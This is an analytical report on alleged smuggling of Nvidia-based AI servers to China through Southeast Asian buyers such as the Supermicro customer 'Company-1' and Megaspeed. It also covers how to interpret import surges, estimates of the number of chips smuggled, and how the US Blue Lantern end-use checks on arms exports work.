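The buyer in the Supermicro case appears in the court papers only as "Company-1". The U.S. Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* (March 2026) describes the charges against Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a Supermicro co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor and broker. Prosecutors allege that the three had Company-1 order servers in its own name for customers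 in China. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States, then shipped them through its facilities in Taiwan to Company-1 in Southeast Asia. Company-1 then allegedly had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them on.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. According to The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026), it accounted for 5% of Supermicro's revenue in those years. Epoch AI estimates that the purchases included about 80,000 chips, which would need 135 to 174 MW with cooling. Few companies in Southeast Asia have that much power, and prosecutors say that Company-1 did not have it.

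Supermicro's compliance staff put holds on shipments and began audits as Company-1's purchases grew, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), an account of the indictment. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to lift the holds, and that Chang helped produce false leases to suggest that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its servers.

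A buyer can defeat this kind of comparison with a false lease, which raises its declared capacity enough to account for the purchases. The reviewer can catch this by asking someone other than the buyer, such as the landlord or the electricity company. The electricity company would know whether it was supplying 135 MW to the address on the lease.

According to the Justice Department, the servers that the indictment explicitly places in China, worth at least $510 million, went there between late April and mid-May 2025. They held about 16,000 chips, shipped in roughly three weeks. The approaching AI Diffusion Rule may explain the timing.

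### What is charged and what is proved

The March indictment charged each man with conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods out of the United States and defraud the government. Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), a Reuters story, lists the same three conspiracies and a fourth count, obstructing justice.

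The plea establishes Sun's guilt and, since a conspiracy needs at least two people, that someone else took part. It does not establish Liaw's role, and US courts do not treat one defendant's plea as proof against another. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court. Sun's sentencing is set for September 2027. Liaw's trial was due in November 2026, but *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that the court moved it to March 2027 after Supermicro received a grand jury subpoena that could matter to the defence.

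Supermicro is not a defendant, as it pointed out on the day of the arrests in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026). The company says that the three men broke its rules and deceived it, and that its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme. Its independent directors have opened an investigation. In May, the company also disclosed a second subpoena from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, according to Fortune (2026).

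### Why the audits failed

Supermicro audited Company-1's stock in August 2025. Prosecutors say the real servers had already left for China and the defendants had replaced them with thousands of non-working replicas. They also say one of the auditors was off site during the audit, enjoying entertainment paid for by Company-1, while Sun supplied photos and videos of the warehouse (Scannell 2026, *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion*). According to the indictment, Chang had arranged for a "friendly" auditor.

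An independent auditor who had visited the warehouse might still have approved the stock, because the replicas carried serial-number stickers and an inspector who matches labels to a sales list assumes that each label is still on its original machine. Prosecutors say that Sun and another broker prepared some of the same replicas again for a Commerce Department check in December 2025, and that Sun lied to the officer who conducted it. It isn't clear whether the officer believed him. Surveillance cameras had recorded the preparations, and the arrests came three months after the check.

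Switching the machines on would have exposed the replicas, because software on a working server can read a serial number from each GPU. An auditor would need to test only a sample. If a quarter of the servers in a warehouse were replicas, ten machines chosen at random would include at least one replica 94% of the time. Random tests can therefore detect the removal of some servers, which a data centre's electricity meter would miss, but the auditor has to choose the machines and test them in person.

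Storage also deserved more suspicion than it seems to have received. Boxed servers draw no power, so Company-1 had no electricity bill to explain, but they also earn nothing while they lose value. A company that writes off its servers over five years loses $500 million a year on $2.5 billion of idle machines. A genuine cloud company might store a delivery for a few months while it waits for a data hall. A company that keeps ordering while earlier purchases sit in a warehouse has either badly delayed construction or another use for the machines.

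### Who could see the gap, and how long they took

In both cases someone saw the mismatch well before the public did. Nvidia would have known how much Supermicro was buying but not necessarily who Company-1 was. Supermicro knew its customer and had the sales figures, and its compliance staff asked for the lease. But the people who allegedly worked to lift the staff's holds included the head of business development, whose job was to increase sales. A compliance lawyer quoted in Fortune called it "a pretty sophisticated scheme" that the compliance function had apparently not detected. The holds suggest that the staff had at least detected the warning signs, and that the company lacked a way to act on them against a senior executive's wishes.

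The checks came too late to keep the hardware out of China. Supermicro's August 2025 audit took place about three months after the $510 million worth of servers had left, and the Commerce inspection about seven months after. According to the indictment, the scheme began around October 2023, almost two and a half years before prosecutors brought charges in March 2026.

BIS had seen Megaspeed's boxed equipment by September 2024, 26 months before the blacklisting. In the meantime most sales to Malaysia needed no licence, so BIS had no pending applications to refuse, and suspicion alone did not stop the next delivery. Anyone with a subscription to trade data could have added up Megaspeed's imports during those two years, but checking that total against the chips on site required access to the sites.

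After visiting the sites, Nvidia knew both how many chips had been ordered and how many the sites held. In April 2026, four months after Bloomberg published its import tally, Nvidia applied for a licence to sell more than 40,000 H200s to New Century Lettall Data Service, a Chinese company with links to Megaspeed and Alice Huang. Vedomosti, citing the New York Times, reports that an investment firm controlled by Huang's sister once owned part of the company. The application was lawful and went to the same department that had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. It became public only when members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released the documents in November.

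## How much a surge proves

Megaspeed and the Supermicro customer came under suspicion because investigators could compare each buyer's orders with its buildings. A surge in a whole country's imports is weaker evidence, because legitimate trade can cause one too. From January to April 2025, Taiwan sent Malaysia an average of $1.6 billion a month in goods under trade codes that include GPUs, four times the monthly average for 2024. Smuggling could account for part of the rise, but so could a data-centre boom, a rush to buy before an American rule took effect, factories assembling servers for other countries, or higher prices per chip.

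### Innocent reasons for a surge

Malaysia has a data-centre boom. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) puts investment since 2021 at nearly $100 billion. In the second quarter of 2026, data-centre demand helped the services sector grow by 5.9%, according to Pinsent Masons' *What the numbers tell us about Malaysia's data centre boom* (2026). Oracle and other American companies are among those expanding there, the Taipei Times (2025) reported.

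Chip sales were also rising worldwide. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, so a country that kept the same share would have seen steep growth. Tom's Hardware's *US imports from Taiwan now exceed imports from China* reports a 93.5% jump in Taiwan's exports of advanced systems and attributes it to the AI boom.

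But Malaysia's imports grew faster than world trade, which rose 65% in the three main customs codes for AI hardware in the year to the first half of 2025. If Malaysia's imports had grown that much from their 2024 average, Taiwan would have shipped Malaysia about $2.7 billion worth in those four months instead of $6.45 billion. The other $3.8 billion, about 110,000 chips at $34,000 each, needs an explanation specific to Malaysia.

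Chinese demand could explain a surge without any smuggling. Tom's Hardware cites media reports that Chinese clients are the main customers of Malaysian cloud data centres. Fortune (2025) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models there and take them home. Daniel Remler, a former head of AI policy at the State Department, says in Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* that nobody gave a straight answer on how so many chips could be going to Southeast Asia "if they were not serving customers in China". Import figures are the same whether the chips serve those customers from Johor or from Shanghai. Data centres' electricity use is more informative, and by 2026 it had grown enough to cover the chips shipped in early 2025.

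The AI Diffusion Rule, due to take full effect on 15 May 2025, gave buyers a reason to hurry. In April 2025, Lennart Heim, a researcher who studies AI chips and export controls, suggested that buyers might be rushing to beat the deadline. A rush brings forward purchases that buyers would have made later, so imports should fall after the deadline.

Malaysia's accelerator imports from Taiwan probably fell after their April peak. In December 2025 Malaysia imported only 1.1 billion ringgit ($270 million) more goods of all kinds from Taiwan than a year earlier (Department of Statistics Malaysia, 2026). Even if accelerator imports in December 2024 were as high as January 2025's $1.12 billion, and accelerators made up the whole increase, the December 2025 figure would be about $1.4 billion, half the peak. It could be higher only if Malaysia had cut its other purchases from Taiwan.

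However, Malaysia's permit requirement, introduced in July 2025, could also have reduced imports by making the country less useful to smugglers. Taiwan's monthly figures could help distinguish between the two explanations. A sharp fall in June would suggest the deadline was the cause, while a fall starting in August would fit the permit rule better. The deadline also gave smugglers a reason to hurry, as the timing of the alleged Supermicro shipments suggests, so a peak in April doesn't show who was buying.

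Server assembly could explain much of the surge. April's imports, about 81,000 accelerators, would fill about 1,125 racks of 72. Supermicro's plant in Johor can produce up to 5,000 racks of all kinds a month, and TrendForce reports that it began shipping at the end of 2024, just before the surge. Most of the goods also appear to have been classified under 8471.80, the code for the baseboards that server factories buy, but this is weak evidence because countries use the codes differently.

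Other parts of Malaysia's chip industry were growing too. South Korea's semiconductor exports to Malaysia rose 99% in 2025. The Asia Business Daily's *Malaysia Ranks First in Korean Semiconductor Export Growth* attributes the rise to Malaysia's role in testing and packaging chips. South Korea's semiconductor exports to Hong Kong, which used to do much of that work, fell by more than 14%.

If the boards were going into servers for export, Malaysia's exports of finished servers should have risen within a few months. The destinations would matter most, because exports to the United States would be an innocent explanation, while exports to China would mean that the factories were supplying the smugglers, knowingly or not.

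Higher prices explain the smallest share of the 2025 surge. The H100s in Epoch AI's smuggling cases cost about $25,000 each, and Megaspeed's mixture of newer chips cost about $34,000 each, or 36% more. Since the value of monthly imports rose fourfold, the number of chips would still have nearly tripled. Prices matter more for later figures. The racks in Megaspeed's contracts with Alibaba's subsidiary cost about $48,000 per chip if each held 72, so a country switching from H100 servers to such racks could nearly double its import bill without buying more chips. Customs weights could help detect this where statistical offices publish them. If value per kilogram rose while total weight stayed flat, higher prices or a change of models would be a likelier cause than more chips.

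### Diversion without a surge

Normal import figures don't prove that nothing is wrong, because a smuggler can keep servers out of any trade series for AI hardware by declaring them as something else. The Associated Press reports that this happened with the servers seized at Kuala Lumpur's airport in October 2026.

Small shipments through several countries are just as hard to see, because their value is too small to show up in national trade totals. The 50 shipments that C4ADS found were worth about $370,000 a month on average. Chinese universities' purchases of restricted chips are smaller still. Tom's Hardware reports that an earlier C4ADS investigation found purchases worth $6.48 million over several years.

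A large diversion can go unnoticed within a larger legitimate flow. Taiwan's shipments to Malaysia fell by 44% between January and February 2025, then tripled in March. With swings that large, a steady diversion of 8,000 chips a month, a tenth of April's total, would not be noticeable. Over a year it would amount to about 97,000 chips, more than Supermicro's customer bought.

Attention to one country can also leave another unwatched. Engadget, summarising a Bloomberg investigation, identifies Supermicro's customer as OBON, a Bangkok company supposedly building AI infrastructure in Thailand. Sales of the $2.5 billion of servers averaged about $100 million a month over two years, while the headlines were about billions going to Malaysia. But Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres operating, and officials say OBON lacked the 100 MW its servers needed. Applying the same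 method to Thailand might have revealed the problem.

The Blackwell rack found in Shanghai shows how little trace a legal first sale can leave. Gigabyte said it had obtained all the required permits for its Malaysian customer, according to The Rakyat Post. The rack came to light without any trade statistics, because a Chinese company offered it as collateral for a 96 million yuan ($14 million) loan and the lender's filing gave its serial number. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* reports that Bloomberg looked up the number in a public warranty database, which listed the manufacturer and model.

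### A worked example

How much a surge should change an analyst's mind depends on how common large diversion is and how often booms without it look suspicious. Nobody has measured either, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose 100 countries have booming accelerator imports, and 20 of the booms hide large diversion. A surge, meaning imports well beyond what declared sites can hold, appears in 90% of those 20 and in 50% of the other 80.

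That makes 18 surges with diversion behind them and 40 without. An analyst who sees a surge and knows nothing else should raise the probability of large diversion from 20% to 18 in 58, or 31%. Diversion is still the less likely explanation. If there is no surge, the probability drops to 2 in 42, about 5%.

Further evidence is easiest to add using odds:

*odds after the evidence = odds before it × (chance of the evidence with diversion ÷ chance of it without diversion)*

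The surge leaves the odds at 18 to 40. Suppose the analyst then finds independent evidence that is five times likelier when there is large diversion. The odds become 90 to 40, a probability of 69%. The starting assumption matters as much as the evidence:

| Share of booms hiding large diversion | Probability after a surge | After a surge and the further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 50% |
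| 20% | 31% | 69% |
| 50% | 64% | 90% |

Reducing false alarms would help too. If only 25% of honest booms produced a surge, a surge alone would raise the probability from 20% to 47%. Better declarations of data-centre capacity, such as those Malaysia is planning, could reduce false alarms because they would leave fewer lawful chips out of the declared total.

The multiplication works only if the findings are independent, meaning that the same innocent cause is unlikely to produce both. The press reports on Malaysia's surge mostly trace back to one post on X, so they count as one piece of evidence. The $3.2 billion mirror gap in server trade between Malaysia and China adds more, but server assembly in Johor could contribute to both the surge and the gap. It would raise Malaysia's imports of boards, and would widen the gap if the finished servers reached China through Hong Kong. Multiplying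 by the full strength of the mirror gap would therefore overstate the evidence.

Strong evidence of one diversion also doesn't establish the scale of diversion. The loan filing from Shanghai makes it almost certain that someone diverted one rack, but it is much weaker evidence about whether tens of thousands of chips left Malaysia in 2025. A count of the machines at a large buyer's sites is more direct evidence on that question.

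### Estimates of the chips smuggled into China

Another way to judge the problem is to estimate the total that reached China and how much of it should appear in trade data. Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025. It combines two methods, one based on chips leaving legitimate supply chains and the other on their sale inside China.

For the diversion method, Epoch AI compiled 12 cases from indictments and news investigations, covering about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for five-sixths of the chips. The remaining cases include one of 5,600 H100s worth $140 million and the Aperia case in Singapore, which involved about 10,000 H100s worth $250 million. Epoch AI reduces the total to account for allegations that may be wrong and chips that may not have reached China. It assumes that between half and all of the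 Supermicro servers arrived, and between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. It also applies a general discount for inaccurate reporting, assuming a median accuracy of 80%.

Epoch AI divides what remains by the share of smuggling that is detected. It estimates this share at 10% to 80%, with a median of about 25%, though a note to the same report gives the range as 10% to 60%. The estimate is based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

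The estimate depends heavily on the guessed share of smuggling that comes to light. In a simplified version that sets the other inputs to the middle of their ranges, known cases account for about 153,000 H100-equivalents. The true total is then about 610,000 if a quarter of smuggling comes to light, 1.5 million if 10% does, and 190,000 if 80% does. Epoch AI's full calculation, which repeatedly draws each uncertain number at random, produces a median of 530,000 with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

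The resale method multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 dealers, a range it took from an earlier estimate. *Wall Street Journal* reporters had counted more than 70, and *The New York Times* nearly 100. Annual sales per dealer range from about 200 to 12,000 chips, with a higher ceiling during the 2025 ban on the H20. Epoch AI then adds chips that bypass the dealers, assuming that dealers handle about 82% of the total. The median estimate is about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

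Epoch AI averages random draws from the two methods, giving more weight to diversion, and gets a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Averaging narrows the range because a high draw from one method is often averaged with a low draw from the other. This narrowing is justified only if the methods' errors are unrelated. Both methods rely partly on the same newspaper investigations, and some cases appear in both lists, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.

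#### Earlier estimates

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a 90% interval of 20,000 to 800,000. Its evidence includes independent reports of large-scale smuggling from six news outlets and a search of three Chinese online marketplaces, which found 132 listings for restricted chips. The advertised stock implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. The researchers call the listing data patchy and probably unreliable, and dealers could easily advertise chips they did not have.

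ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by the analyst Aqib Zakaria, extended the CNAS figure to 2025. Epoch AI compares the medians:

| Period | Earlier estimate, chips | Epoch AI, chips | Earlier estimate, H100-equivalents | Epoch AI, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 136,000 (CNAS) | 169,000 | 103,000 | 159,000 |
| 2025 | 216,000 (ChinaTalk) | 280,000 | 312,000 | 480,000 |
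| Both years | 378,000 | 466,000 | 452,000 | 663,000 |

The yearly medians do not add up exactly to the two-year medians because the distributions are skewed. Epoch AI's total is 23% higher than ChinaTalk's in chips but 47% higher in computing capacity, because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers handled newer models. About half of the chips in its 2025 estimate are B200s or B300s, while ChinaTalk assumed mostly H100s.

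The three estimates are closely related, so they support one another less than they appear to. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS number, and Epoch AI used the CNAS method for its resale estimate. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical dealer sells, part of that error carries over to the other two.

The 2024 figures are now mainly useful as history, because they describe a market of Hopper and older chips, before the H20 ban raised demand and before Blackwells became the chips Chinese buyers most wanted. None of the three estimates covers 2026, when arrests and investigations may have reduced smuggling and the United States allowed H200 sales.

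*The Information*'s claim about Megaspeed's network could push the figures up, because 240,000 chips would be half of Epoch AI's median count. According to Outlook India, Reuters could not verify the claim, and the account also describes customers in China renting chips abroad, so some of the hardware may never have entered China. The account covers H100s, H200s and some A100s, whereas more than half of Megaspeed's recorded imports were Blackwells. An analyst therefore cannot simply replace Epoch AI's 50,000 missing Megaspeed chips with 240,000.

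### Whether the trade gaps fit the totals

At $34,000 each, the 466,000 chips in Epoch AI's median estimate would be worth about $15.8 billion, and the 211,000 at the low end of its range would be worth $7.2 billion. The Malaysia–China mirror gap of $3.2 billion is a fifth of the median value and nearly half of the low one. But Chinese buyers may have declared the marked-up price they paid, and at $50,000 per chip the gap would represent only 64,000 chips.

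If Supermicro's servers went from Thailand to China, they are not part of the Malaysian gap and can be added to it. The total is then at most $5.7 billion, a little over a third of Epoch AI's median estimate. For that estimate to be right, there must have been a lot of smuggling through other countries, or smuggling that neither customs service recorded as servers. That isn't implausible, since Epoch AI assumes most of the trade goes undetected, but the mirror gap is then only compatible with the estimate and does little to confirm it.

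Mirror gaps for Thailand, Singapore, Vietnam and Indonesia would be a better test. If China recorded importing billions more in servers from those countries than they recorded exporting to China, the median would look more likely. If the gaps were close to zero, the higher estimates could be right only if a large trade did not appear in Chinese customs records. A jump in the Malaysian gap in spring 2025 would also link that gap to the import surge.

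Total chip stocks cannot settle how much computing capacity China has gained through smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts China's share of the computing capacity accumulated since 2022 at about 10%, including chips made in China. By the April estimate, China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories, out of roughly 22 million worldwide. Adding smuggled chips raises China's share to 7% under the low estimate of smuggling and 13% under the high one. The 10% figure falls between the two and covers a later date.

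### Objections from Nvidia and others

Nvidia long disputed that chip diversion was a problem. In Tom's Hardware's *There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion* (2025), Jensen Huang argues that Blackwell systems are easy to keep track of because they weigh nearly two tons. In March 2026, Axios' *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand* (2026) reported that the industry had repeatedly denied that smuggling was happening, while the White House had played it down.

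The argument that AI racks are too heavy to smuggle was never strong, because ordinary freight companies move heavier things every day. The rack in Shanghai was a type that can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms. On 3 December 2026, Huang conceded to the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China. AP's *Jensen Huang concedes that Nvidia chips have been smuggled* reports that he blamed a supply chain too complicated to track and said Nvidia had no evidence that Megaspeed had smuggled chips.

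Huang also told the senators that servers often sit in boxes for weeks or months before anyone sets them up. This is a good reason not to read too much into a surge, but it is a weaker defence of Megaspeed. Huang said Nvidia had got the impression that the company "didn't want us to look at all the boxes", which a delay in finishing the building would not explain. Nvidia's top lawyer then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list.

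Nvidia also disputes that it is suspicious for a company to buy more servers than it can house. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country was an opportunity for America, and that servers help young companies raise money and secure data-centre space. Some new cloud companies probably do buy servers before they have room for them. But a growth plan should lead to a working data centre within a year or two, and OBON's alleged purchases continued for two years without a data centre large enough to hold them.

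In March 2025, Malaysia's government said that its inquiry into suspected shipments of servers with advanced Nvidia chips had found no evidence of them, according to the Taipei Times. The more likely the inquiry was to find such shipments, the more reassuring this result is. Malaysia did not yet require export permits for these chips, and a search of the paperwork alone would probably have missed any false declarations.

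Chinese buyers probably still want smuggled Nvidia chips, although Nvidia argues that Huawei's progress has removed the need for them. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026. Bloomberg found operators in western China building dozens of data centres that could house 115,000 restricted Nvidia processors, and its sources say US officials now believe China has already smuggled in at least that many.

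## Blue Lantern: how the United States checks arms exports

When trade figures or a customer's orders raise suspicion, a government can ask the buyer where the goods are or send someone to look. Officials call this an end-use check. The US State Department has run these checks on arms exports since 1990 through its Blue Lantern programme. Ordinary AI chips fall outside Blue Lantern because they are dual-use goods, which the Commerce Department checks itself. But Blue Lantern is the longest-running American programme of end-use checks with published results, and those results show how much such checks can establish.

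### Law and scope

Blue Lantern began as an administrative practice, and Congress gave it a legal basis in 1996 with section 40A of the Arms Export Control Act. The U.S. Code's *End-use monitoring of defense articles and defense services* requires the president to monitor exported arms and refers to Blue Lantern by name. The programme must give "reasonable assurance" that recipients use the goods for the agreed purpose and follow US conditions on use, transfer and security. Congress asked for particular attention to sensitive technology and to goods that are easy to divert or dangerous in the wrong hands. AI chips would arguably fit that description, but the section covers only defence articles and services.

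According to the State Department's *End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles and Defense Services Commercial Exports FY 2017*, Blue Lantern covers only exports that go through commercial channels and need State's approval. In practice, these are goods and services on the US Munitions List, which has 21 categories, from firearms to submarines. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *End-use monitoring* section, all such exports are subject to the programme, though State checks only 1% to 2% of them.

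The Pentagon runs a separate programme, Golden Sentry, for weapons that the US government itself transfers to other governments. Its staff at US embassies make scheduled visits to the recipients' storage sites, according to RAND (2024), and the most sensitive items require an inventory by serial number.

### One check from start to finish

To sell night-vision goggles to a foreign police force through a local dealer, an American company applies for a licence from the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls. The directorate checks the names on the application against its watch list, an internal database of about 295,000 entities that range from companies needing a closer look to parties barred from receiving American arms.

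A match rarely leads to a check. In fiscal 2025, which ended in September 2025, officials reviewed 173,514 matches and began just over 390 checks, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade-law firm that summarises State's annual reports. The watch list grew by about 54,000 names that year, but the directorate made only 3,750 new entries, so most of the growth must have come some other way, perhaps from importing another list in bulk.

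*Export Controls* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes two other routes to a check. An analyst may notice a warning sign in the buyer, the goods, the country or the shipping arrangements. A licensing officer or another part of the government, such as the Defense Department, may also refer the case. After delivery, a tip about diversion or misuse can prompt an inquiry too.

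The directorate then sends a cable to the US embassy in the buyer's country, sometimes with specific questions. In a pre-licence check, embassy staff try to confirm who the dealer is, whether the police force really ordered the goggles and whether the details match the application. In a post-shipment verification, they ask whether the goggles arrived and the force is using them as the licence allows. State can also check a sale between approval and shipment if new information raises doubts, but such checks are rare.

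Embassy staff make inquiries by writing to the host government or another party. The directorate also recommends visits, especially to companies it has not dealt with before. According to its guidebook, a visit can reveal details of a company's ownership, security and inventory procedures that letters and phone calls may miss. For example, a police force can confirm by letter that it ordered goggles, but counting them requires a visit to the storeroom.

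The embassy reports back by cable, and the directorate in Washington decides the result. It closes the case as favourable if the facts in the application are confirmed. According to the National Law Review, it records an unfavourable result when the embassy's findings contradict the application or nobody can verify the facts. If the embassy could not finish the check for practical reasons, the directorate can close the case as "no action" and reopen it later.

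If a check before the sale is unfavourable, State can deny the licence, return the application or attach conditions. After the sale, State can suspend or revoke the licence, which stops further deliveries but doesn't recover the goggles already delivered. The directorate also updates its watch list, so the dealer's next application is more likely to get a closer look. State can refer serious cases to its own compliance office, which can seek civil penalties, or to law enforcement.

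GAO counted 85 referrals to the compliance office from 4,361 Blue Lantern checks in fiscal years 2013 to 2021, about 2%. Over the same period, the office received 8,547 voluntary disclosures from companies reporting their own possible violations, so Blue Lantern supplied only about 1% of the leads from these two sources. Outside checks are more useful when a company is unlikely to report itself, for example when a dealer has resold goggles to a barred country.

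In fiscal 2019 State added a check for changes of ownership. When one foreign company buys another that handles American arms, officials may review the acquired firm's management and security controls. State had done about 50 of these reviews by the time of GAO's audit. It usually leaves them out of its totals because they concern a company rather than a particular sale.

### What the checks found

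State began about 390 checks in 82 countries in fiscal 2025, up from 292 in 70 countries the year before. It closed more than 350 cases and found 27% of them unfavourable, compared with 36% in fiscal 2024. Some checks run over into the next year, so the cases closed in a year were not all begun that year.

| Fiscal year | Checks begun | Cases closed | Unfavourable | Refusal to cooperate | Unauthorised re-export or transfer |
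|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 281 | 256 | 77 (30%) | 29 | 4 |
| 2022 | 305 | 226 | 67 (30%) | 25 | 3 |
| 2024 | 292 | 341 | 123 (36%) | 32 | 4 |
| 2025 | Over 390 | Over 350 | About 95 (27%) | 55 | Not listed |

The most common reason for an unfavourable finding in 2025 was refusal to cooperate, with 55 cases. In 29 cases, officials had derogatory information about a foreign party or considered it unreliable. In 20, they could not confirm that the buyer had ordered or received the goods. In nine, they could not confirm that a foreign party existed, and in five the buyer lacked secure storage.

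Those figures add up to 118, which is a third of the closed cases, not 27%. State probably records more than one reason for some cases. For example, a dealer who ignores the embassy's letters has refused to cooperate and has also left the embassy unable to confirm the order. In fiscal 2021, too, just four of the reasons added up to 91, although GAO counted 77 unfavourable cases. The reasons Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg lists for 2024 add up to only 107 for 123 cases, so its list must leave some out.

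The reasons for unfavourable findings changed more than the overall rate. Refusals, unconfirmed orders and unconfirmed parties together rose from 43 in 2024 to 84 in 2025, while unfavourable cases fell by almost a quarter. The 2025 list has no equivalent to the 22 findings in 2024 that involved an unlicensed party. State's unfavourable findings thus came to depend more on what officials could not verify than on misconduct they had found.

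The regional rates vary widely from year to year because some are based on very few cases. South and Central Asia's unfavourable rate rose from 16.7% in 2024 to 50% in 2025. The region accounted for only 2% of the checks begun in 2024, or about six, and one unfavourable case in six would be 16.7%.

In East Asia and the Pacific, the region that includes Malaysia and Singapore, the rate fell from 36.2% to 23%. The region's share of new checks rose from 19% to 37%, which would mean a rise from about 55 to about 145. The comparison is rough, because the regional shares for 2024 add up to only 72%. The rate may have fallen because buyers in the region became more reliable, or because officials checked more widely and included sales that looked less suspicious.

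### Why an unfavourable finding is not a diversion

The unfavourable rate covers only cases that officials chose because something looked wrong. In fiscal 2021 State began checks on 281 of 19,125 authorisations and requests, or 1.5%. If nothing was wrong with any of the others, the 77 unfavourable findings closed that year would be about 0.4% of the total. The real figure is probably higher, because some dishonest buyers raise no warning signs. Only checks on a random sample could show how much higher, and State's published selection criteria do not include random sampling.

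Many unfavourable findings also come before anything has left the United States. In 2004, for example, a pre-licence check on pistols bound for Central America found that the supposed end user was a front company set up by a firearms retailer under investigation for breaking local gun laws. State denied the licence, so the check may have prevented a diversion, but none had taken place. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) described the case after obtaining State's list of unfavourable findings under the Freedom of Information Act.

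The list showed three unfavourable findings on spare parts for Pakistan's F-16 fighter jets in fiscal 2003, but FAS could not tell whether State had blocked suspicious orders or caught Pakistan breaking its promises after delivery. Blocking the orders would be a success for the programme, whereas broken promises would mean that the parts had already been misused. An annual count of unfavourable findings does not distinguish between these cases.

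Refusal to cooperate is even harder to interpret. A dealer who has resold the goods may avoid answering the embassy, but an honest company may also fail to answer because it considers its inventory private or has lost its only English speaker. Jensen Huang had the impression that Megaspeed did not want Nvidia to look in all its boxes. Such reluctance would count as non-cooperation under Blue Lantern's categories. It is a good reason to stop selling to the company, but it does not establish that any chips went to China.

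Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Rate of Problems Holding Steady* reports that 67 of the 226 cases closed in fiscal 2022 were unfavourable, but that State documented no instances of potential or actual diversion. According to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Blue Lantern End Use Monitoring Report*, State referred seven of the 67 to its compliance office. It also found three unauthorised re-exports or transfers. Those would ordinarily count as diversion, so State must use the word more narrowly, but it does not seem to have published its definition.

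Of these figures, unauthorised re-exports and transfers come closest to a count of diversions. The table lists 11 in fiscal 2021, 2022 and 2024 combined, or 1.3% of the 823 cases State closed in those years. State found 267 cases, or 32%, unfavourable. The 1.3% is a share of suspicious cases, so it does not apply to arms exports in general.

State can turn down a licence application because a letter went unanswered, but that would be almost useless as proof in a criminal trial. US prosecutors have to show that a person knew the export needed a licence and deliberately broke the law, which Justice Department officials told GAO is difficult without documents. Prosecutors often charge fraud or sanctions violations instead.

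The unfavourable rate also depends on how State counts cases. In 2012 it began 820 checks, and 20% of the results were unfavourable, according to the Export Law Blog. By fiscal 2019 the unfavourable share had passed 40%, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export End Use Checks Continue to Find Problems*. That year State began counting only applications directly related to a check, rather than every application that a finding could indirectly affect. State said the old method could include irrelevant cases and give false assurance. The change probably accounts for part of both the fall in checks and the rise in the unfavourable rate, so the two periods are not comparable.

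### What the checks can miss

A favourable finding covers only what the embassy could confirm at the time, and the buyer can move the goods afterwards. A buyer can also mislead an inspector during a visit, as the alleged replica servers in the Supermicro case suggest. Blue Lantern checks that rely on letters are easier to cheat, because a dishonest buyer only has to write a convincing reply or get an official to vouch for the sale.

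State can also lose access when checks matter most. After Russia's invasion in February 2022, it suspended routine checks in Ukraine and instead verified transactions through the Ukrainian embassy in Washington, relying on the recipient's own government to vouch for the recipient. Checks inside the country resumed in fiscal 2023, with a limited number of site visits.

Smugglers may also send goods through countries that attract little suspicion. In fiscal 2002, 26% of State's 50 unfavourable checks involved possible transshipment through allied countries, mostly of aircraft spare parts. Chip smugglers who use a friendly country such as Malaysia or Singapore also attract less suspicion. State could look for such cases among the few thousand companies that trade in aircraft parts, but only when an exporter needed a licence or State received a tip.

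Blue Lantern now has some indirect influence on dual-use goods. Since fiscal 2020 the State Department has shared its watch list with the Bureau of Industry and Security, so a company that evaded questions about aircraft parts may get more scrutiny when it orders AI servers. An executive order of February 2026 requires the departments of War (formerly Defense), State and Commerce to form a group to improve end-use monitoring, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order, 'Establishing an America First Arms Transfer Strategy'*.

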